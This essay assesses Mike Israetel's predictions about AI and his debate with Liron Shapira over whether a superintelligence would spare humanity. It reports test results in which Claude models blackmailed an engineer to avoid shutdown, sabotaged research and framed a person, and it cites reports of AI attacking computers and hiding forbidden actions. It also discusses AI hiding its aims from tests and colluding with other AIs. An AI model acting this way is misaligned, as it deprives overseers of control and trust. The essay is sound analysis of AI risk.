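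On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Israetel deserves credit for predicting notable discoveries towards the end of the year.

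The other sciences may not keep the same pace. A computer can check a proof in Lean without an experiment, but finding out whether a longevity drug keeps people healthy for longer takes years. Even if AI discovered a very good one in 2026, doctors couldn't know that yet. His prediction of such drugs in 2027 will therefore be hard to judge on time unless he counts promising candidates as successes.

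Office work is a fairer test, since so much of it is done on a computer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are. He thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Israetel's definition doesn't require that, because "many important types" allows for exceptions. The phrase is so loose that he and a critic could agree on every fact about AI in 2027 and still disagree about whether he was right.

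The industrial part of the forecast is easier to measure, and official American figures show little sign of it so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, towards the bottom of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour takes about 33 years to double. But the quarter ended in September, before Israetel's flood of discoveries was due, and companies take time to change how they work. Lockwood reports that Amodei, too, allowed one to five years for powerful AI to spread through white-collar jobs. The figure is good evidence that no broad industrial revolution had reached the American economy by the autumn, but it can't rule one out for 2027.

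The two AI researchers whom Patel brought together in late November thought superintelligence, in the usual, stricter sense, was still in the future. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the world was already in "the Singularity", a supposed period of runaway technological change. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) scorned his announcement and similar essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg.

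Israetel is more cautious about machines in the physical world. The forecast that robots will be working in factories and homes by 2030 seems reasonable, especially if Erdil is right that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Running an industrial economy without people is much harder. AI would have to mine lithium and tantalum, make its own chips and build its own robot bodies, and Israetel thinks the world is far closer to 0% than to 100% of the way there. He told Shapira in May 2026 that this would take five to ten years if he was being "psychotically optimistic", and perhaps fifteen. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is close to the later estimate. Israetel's case for safety relies partly on this delay, because an AI that still needs people to run its mines has a strong reason to keep them alive.

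## His argument that superintelligence will not destroy humanity

Israetel is sure that AI will become able to kill everyone, and has said that "if ASI really wants to kill us, we're not gonna stop it." In the May 2026 debate he told Shapira that AI might have this ability by the early to mid 2030s. He suggested it could use an airborne virus that kills 95% of people, or tiny drones, built in a hidden factory in northern Canada, that enter people's noses while they sleep.

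Israetel and Shapira disagree about whether a superintelligence would want to destroy humanity. Shapira puts his P(doom), the probability he gives to an AI catastrophe, at 50%. When Shapira asked him for his own in 2026, Israetel answered "Bunch of zeros repeating", with a one somewhere after them.

In the scenario Shapira thinks most likely, an AI comes to run many devices, stops answering to most people, and can't be corrected by anyone. It might keep humans alive as "powerless zoo animals", or it might pursue some signal left over from its training that means nothing to anyone. Shapira admits he can't say exactly how this would happen. Israetel replied that Shapira was skipping the most important step, explaining why an AI would turn on people at all, and gave five main reasons for thinking it wouldn't.

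### AI needs human industry

Israetel says an AI that attacked people while it still depended on them would be like the scorpion in the fable, which stings the frog carrying it across a river and dies too. He adds that a superintelligence is weakest when it is new, so attacking early would be foolish.

Shapira objected that an AI doesn't need robots if it can pay or persuade millions of people to act for it. Israetel conceded that an AI with a cult could have its followers kill other people and keep the lithium mines open, so the danger might come sooner. But he thought an AI wouldn't risk a war between humans, because somebody might bomb its data centres or destroy the power grid.

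This is a good argument against a sudden early massacre, but it is mostly about timing. Israetel also said that a superintelligence with bad aims would pretend to love people "until the very end". If that's right, its friendliness while it still depends on them is poor evidence of what it will do afterwards. An AI that needs workers could also take power over them, which is closer to what Shapira fears.

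Waiting could also be risky for the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. An AI in that position has a reason to disable humanity early, even if it still needs some people alive.

### No single AI will dominate

Israetel thinks a singleton, an agent or system powerful enough to prevent any rival from challenging it, is very unlikely to emerge, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are so close together that nobody can say which is ahead. When Shapira asked what would happen if China made a breakthrough, Israetel said American spies would soon steal it. He also said that turning a lead in AI into economic and then military supremacy would take years, and that the United States would not be idle during that time.

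He therefore expects a rogue AI to be heavily outnumbered. If one copy of Grok turned evil, it would have to fight every copy of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and every other copy of Grok. Although he said he knows nothing about network security, he cites the internet as a precedent. People expected viruses to ruin it, but he says they failed because the defenders had more money and better people.

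Shapira accepted that defenders might keep their advantage online, but gave two reasons to doubt it. He said that most of the best hackers have preferred a good salary to prison, and that this restraint disappears once machines have the same skill. An AI could also work through people, for instance by building an online movement whose members include pilots with access to nuclear weapons. Israetel answered that the defenders' AIs would have more computing power and would spot manipulation on that scale.

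Having more AIs on the good side helps most when defenders can contain or undo an attack. A virus with a 95% death rate, Israetel's own example, would be much harder to contain. Friendly AIs might detect it early or design a vaccine, but they would have to do so before it spread, and the attacker would need to succeed only once.

His argument also depends on the other AIs siding with humanity. Companies that train their systems in similar ways could give them similar faults, and several powerful AIs could make deals with one another that harm people. At a conference in Berkeley in June, Shapira (2026) argued that the eventual balance between superintelligences would be lethal even if they were aligned, meaning that their goals matched what people intend.

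### Developers give AI good goals

Israetel said we know "almost exactly" what goals a superintelligence will start with, because AI companies supply them. One of his examples is Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. He considers today's chatbots kinder than any human being. He compares putting one in charge to crowning an exceptionally kind person, who would be much less likely than Stalin or Mao to open concentration camps.

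Shapira said he might well trust Claude's moral judgement over an average person's. He was more worried about an AI that can run a company or an army. Such an AI, he said, would also need the ruthlessness of a program such as AlphaGo, whose moves at the board game Go looked bizarre until it won. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay responding to the pessimists, gives a similar summary of their central argument, which is that developers train AI on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster, and then can't predict what it will do with far more power and options.

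Anthropic has tested how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, which at first misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

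The most encouraging result came from training on conversations quite different from the tests, in which the user had the ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. These conversations worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader check of its conduct. Training directly on imitations of the tests had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

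Israetel is therefore right that developers can teach an AI to behave well and that some of that training carries over to situations it didn't cover. But Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues focused on a few kinds of misconduct in older models and also found that some methods carried over while others didn't.

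Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes bad intentions harder to spot. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem. This is hard to reconcile with knowing a future system's goals "almost exactly", though it doesn't mean that Claude is secretly hostile. A company can write down the values it wants, but it still has to train the model to have them and find out whether the training worked.

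### Would a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

In a thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Israetel thinks this is absurd. He told Shapira that even ChatGPT can explain why the goal is stupid, and that a superintelligence would control its own architecture and drop the goal. People already have some of this control. A thirsty traveller doesn't run past armed customs officers to reach a drinking fountain, and Buddhist monks have burned themselves to death without moving.

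Israetel disagrees with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On that view, a brilliant AI could have making paperclips as its goal. Israetel thinks that enough intelligence and self-control would replace such a goal with "long-term rational best self-interest". When Shapira suggested this meant a clever AI must be nice, Israetel said no, and that the AI would put humans to their most valuable use.

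But the AI would have to judge its goal by some standard. If it wants only paperclips, it will expect a version of itself with a different goal to make fewer of them, so it has a reason to keep the goal it has. The traveller stays in line because he wants to live as well as drink. Shapira made the related point that a mixture of goals is still a goal, and that nobody knows what the mixture will contain. Israetel's examples do suggest that an AI with several motives could restrain one of them, and a system trained on human writing may well have several, but the examples don't show that survival and curiosity would outweigh the others.

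Shapira compared an AI to a car. He said most of what developers build is an engine that can go anywhere, and the part that steers it is small. He asked what would happen if somebody accidentally flipped a minus sign in the steering code. Israetel said the AI would know what its makers had meant and would report the mistake. But this assumes the AI would still want to do what they meant, and the error might have changed that.

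Israetel's better reply was that if one small error could redirect a superintelligence, people could use the same weakness to stop it. Shapira answered that a mistake made before release may be impossible to fix once the system is running and has seized resources.

A superintelligence that can rewrite its goals may not stay stuck with a bad one, but it may not keep a good one either. Israetel accepts that it "can totally just unweave" whatever kindness its developers put in. He therefore needs a reason for it to spare people that doesn't depend on its training, and he thinks its self-interest provides one.

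### Destroying people would destroy knowledge

In the 2025 debate, Shapira and Israetel spent more than twenty minutes on whether AI would keep people around to study them. Israetel argues that intelligence is the most useful thing an AI can have, whatever else it wants, and that Earth is the most complex thing in the solar system. He says a superintelligence in a data centre can't be sure that what people have written is accurate, so it will want to study the world for itself.

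In 2026 he added that a superintelligence would also want to improve the world. He argued that destroying a complex system takes little or no knowledge. Keeping one stable is harder, as doctors find with a gunshot victim, and improving one is harder still. Helping humanity flourish would therefore be the best possible test of an AI's understanding, while killing everyone would make it "in the long term stupider". It might one day need that understanding against hostile aliens.

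Shapira thinks an AI that wanted to spread through the galaxy would be more likely to run Earth as a factory at 300 degrees Celsius. He compared the planet to a hard drive that already has something on it. An AI could write anything there, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if what it most wanted was already on the drive.

Israetel's answer to this weakens his own argument. He said that if an AI had to destroy Earth for its resources, it would first digitise "the essence of almost every known phenomenon", down to nearly the atomic level, and then "it could toast the whole Earth". He doubted that it would, since there is only one Earth. But an AI that wants people for what it can learn from them has less reason to keep them the more it learns. It may also need only a few people to study, and may be able to learn from them without treating them well, as biologists do with laboratory mice.

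If many people are uploaded minds by then, as he expects, they might not mind losing the planet. That would help only if the AI kept the uploads running as people with lives of their own, and it could preserve the same information just as well by storing a perfect scan of each person.

A superintelligence might give up very little by sparing Earth, because there is so much energy elsewhere. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, agrees that it would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he thinks making it care a tiny bit is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11. Israetel hoped to avoid that problem by relying on the AI's curiosity instead of care, but curiosity doesn't protect people once it is satisfied.

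### Cooperation pays

Israetel's last argument is based on comparative advantage, an idea associated with the economist David Ricardo that explains why someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose an AI can design 100 machines or inspect 100 mines in an hour, while a person can design one machine or inspect ten mines. To inspect one mine, the AI gives up one design, but the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the AI gives the person half a design for each inspection, both gain.

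Shapira objected that the theory compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of killing the other party and taking their land. Israetel replied that conquest uses resources too, and that an AI could use them on a nearby star instead, just as nobody goes into the desert to kill a random coyote. But he had said earlier in the debate that an AI can copy itself, and so can both stay on Earth and leave.

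Conquest could become more attractive to an AI as it grows more capable. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units a year from Earth without people and 90 from trading with them, and that conquest would mean a one-time loss of 1,000 units. Conquest would bring in an extra 10 units a year, so the AI would need a century to recover the loss. If it became so capable that trade was worth only 10 units a year and conquest meant losing only 90, it would recover the loss in a year. Israetel treats an AI's growing power as a reason for it to ignore people, but that power would also make people easier to remove. He also expects a superintelligence to plan billions of years ahead, so even a century's wait might not deter it.

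He conceded that the value of human work to an AI would be "very tiny" by 2040. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car.

Israetel also believes that morality is game theory that evolution built into human feelings, so an AI with a better grasp of game theory would be more moral than people are. Shapira replied that humans evolved to cooperate because each has one body, has to sleep and depends on others, none of which applies to an AI that could control everything around it. Israetel pointed out that Stalin ruled for decades without anyone killing him in his sleep, then acknowledged that this supported Shapira's point. He also argued that a clever, selfish person becomes a chief executive rather than a murderer, because murder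 isn't in that person's interest. But that is partly because police and courts punish murder, and they couldn't punish a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

### Multiplying the obstacles

Shapira was puzzled that Israetel offered so many separate reasons. Israetel said the number of reasons was why his P(doom) was so low. He argued that if he has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, his chance of being wrong about all of them is 1% times 1% times 1%, and so on.

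The multiplication works only if the reasons fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four reasons to expect humanity to avoid disaster, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, all four fail 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all four at once, the total rises to about 5%, roughly 500 times higher, almost entirely because of the shared cause.

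An AI that had learned to hide its aims could pass its developers' tests, and companies would then trust it to check other AIs and to automate the mines and factories it depends on. Israetel wants AI to take over much of the auditing because he expects it to do the job far better than people, so one undetected fault could weaken several of his safeguards at once. By his own account, two of his five reasons also weaken over time, since he expects AI to need neither human industry nor much trade with humans by about 2040.

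He also counts only one attempt, whereas Shapira kept saying that "it only takes one" badly steered system. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. These numbers are also only illustrative, and they don't support Shapira's 50%, which rests on a scenario he calls fuzzy. But they do show that a long list of obstacles isn't enough to bring the risk close to zero.

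Israetel may not entirely believe the zeros himself. At the end of the debate he thanked Shapira and said that if superintelligence spares humanity, it will be "in large part because you and yours made sure we were aware". Warnings can make that much difference only if the danger is real.

### Consciousness, guidance and life afterwards

Israetel expects superintelligence to be far more conscious than people, since it might watch a million webcams at once and follow all its conversations around the world. But he defines consciousness as self-awareness, and a million webcams would mostly make an AI more aware of things other than itself. Shapira asked whether a chatbot is conscious while comforting someone about a bad day and not thinking about itself. Israetel said it might model itself to some extent as it worked out a reply. Shapira said he was confused about where to draw the line.

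Israetel expects to eventually take AI's guidance even on what it means to be a good person. He thinks developers will align AI with the best human values, and that it will then "begin to align us" with better ones. He also predicts that AI will be so useful and persuasive that people will never turn against it, which he finds reassuring because it makes war less likely. Shapira, who takes plenty of advice from AI himself, sees this persuasiveness as a reason to fear AI long before there are robot armies. If the AI's values were wrong, people who relied on its judgement would find it hard to notice.

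In the future Israetel hopes for, AI makes people healthier, cleverer and more peaceful, at first so that they can build it better data centres. People then adopt genetic engineering and machine parts, and most eventually give up their bodies to live in the cloud. The AI might leave parts of Earth alone to see what the shrimp evolve into, or it might record everything on the planet and then turn it all into computing hardware. Shapira would like to be uploaded too, if it comes to that. Israetel said "most people" would upload, but he didn't explain what would happen to anyone who wanted to stay on Earth if the AI converted the whole planet.
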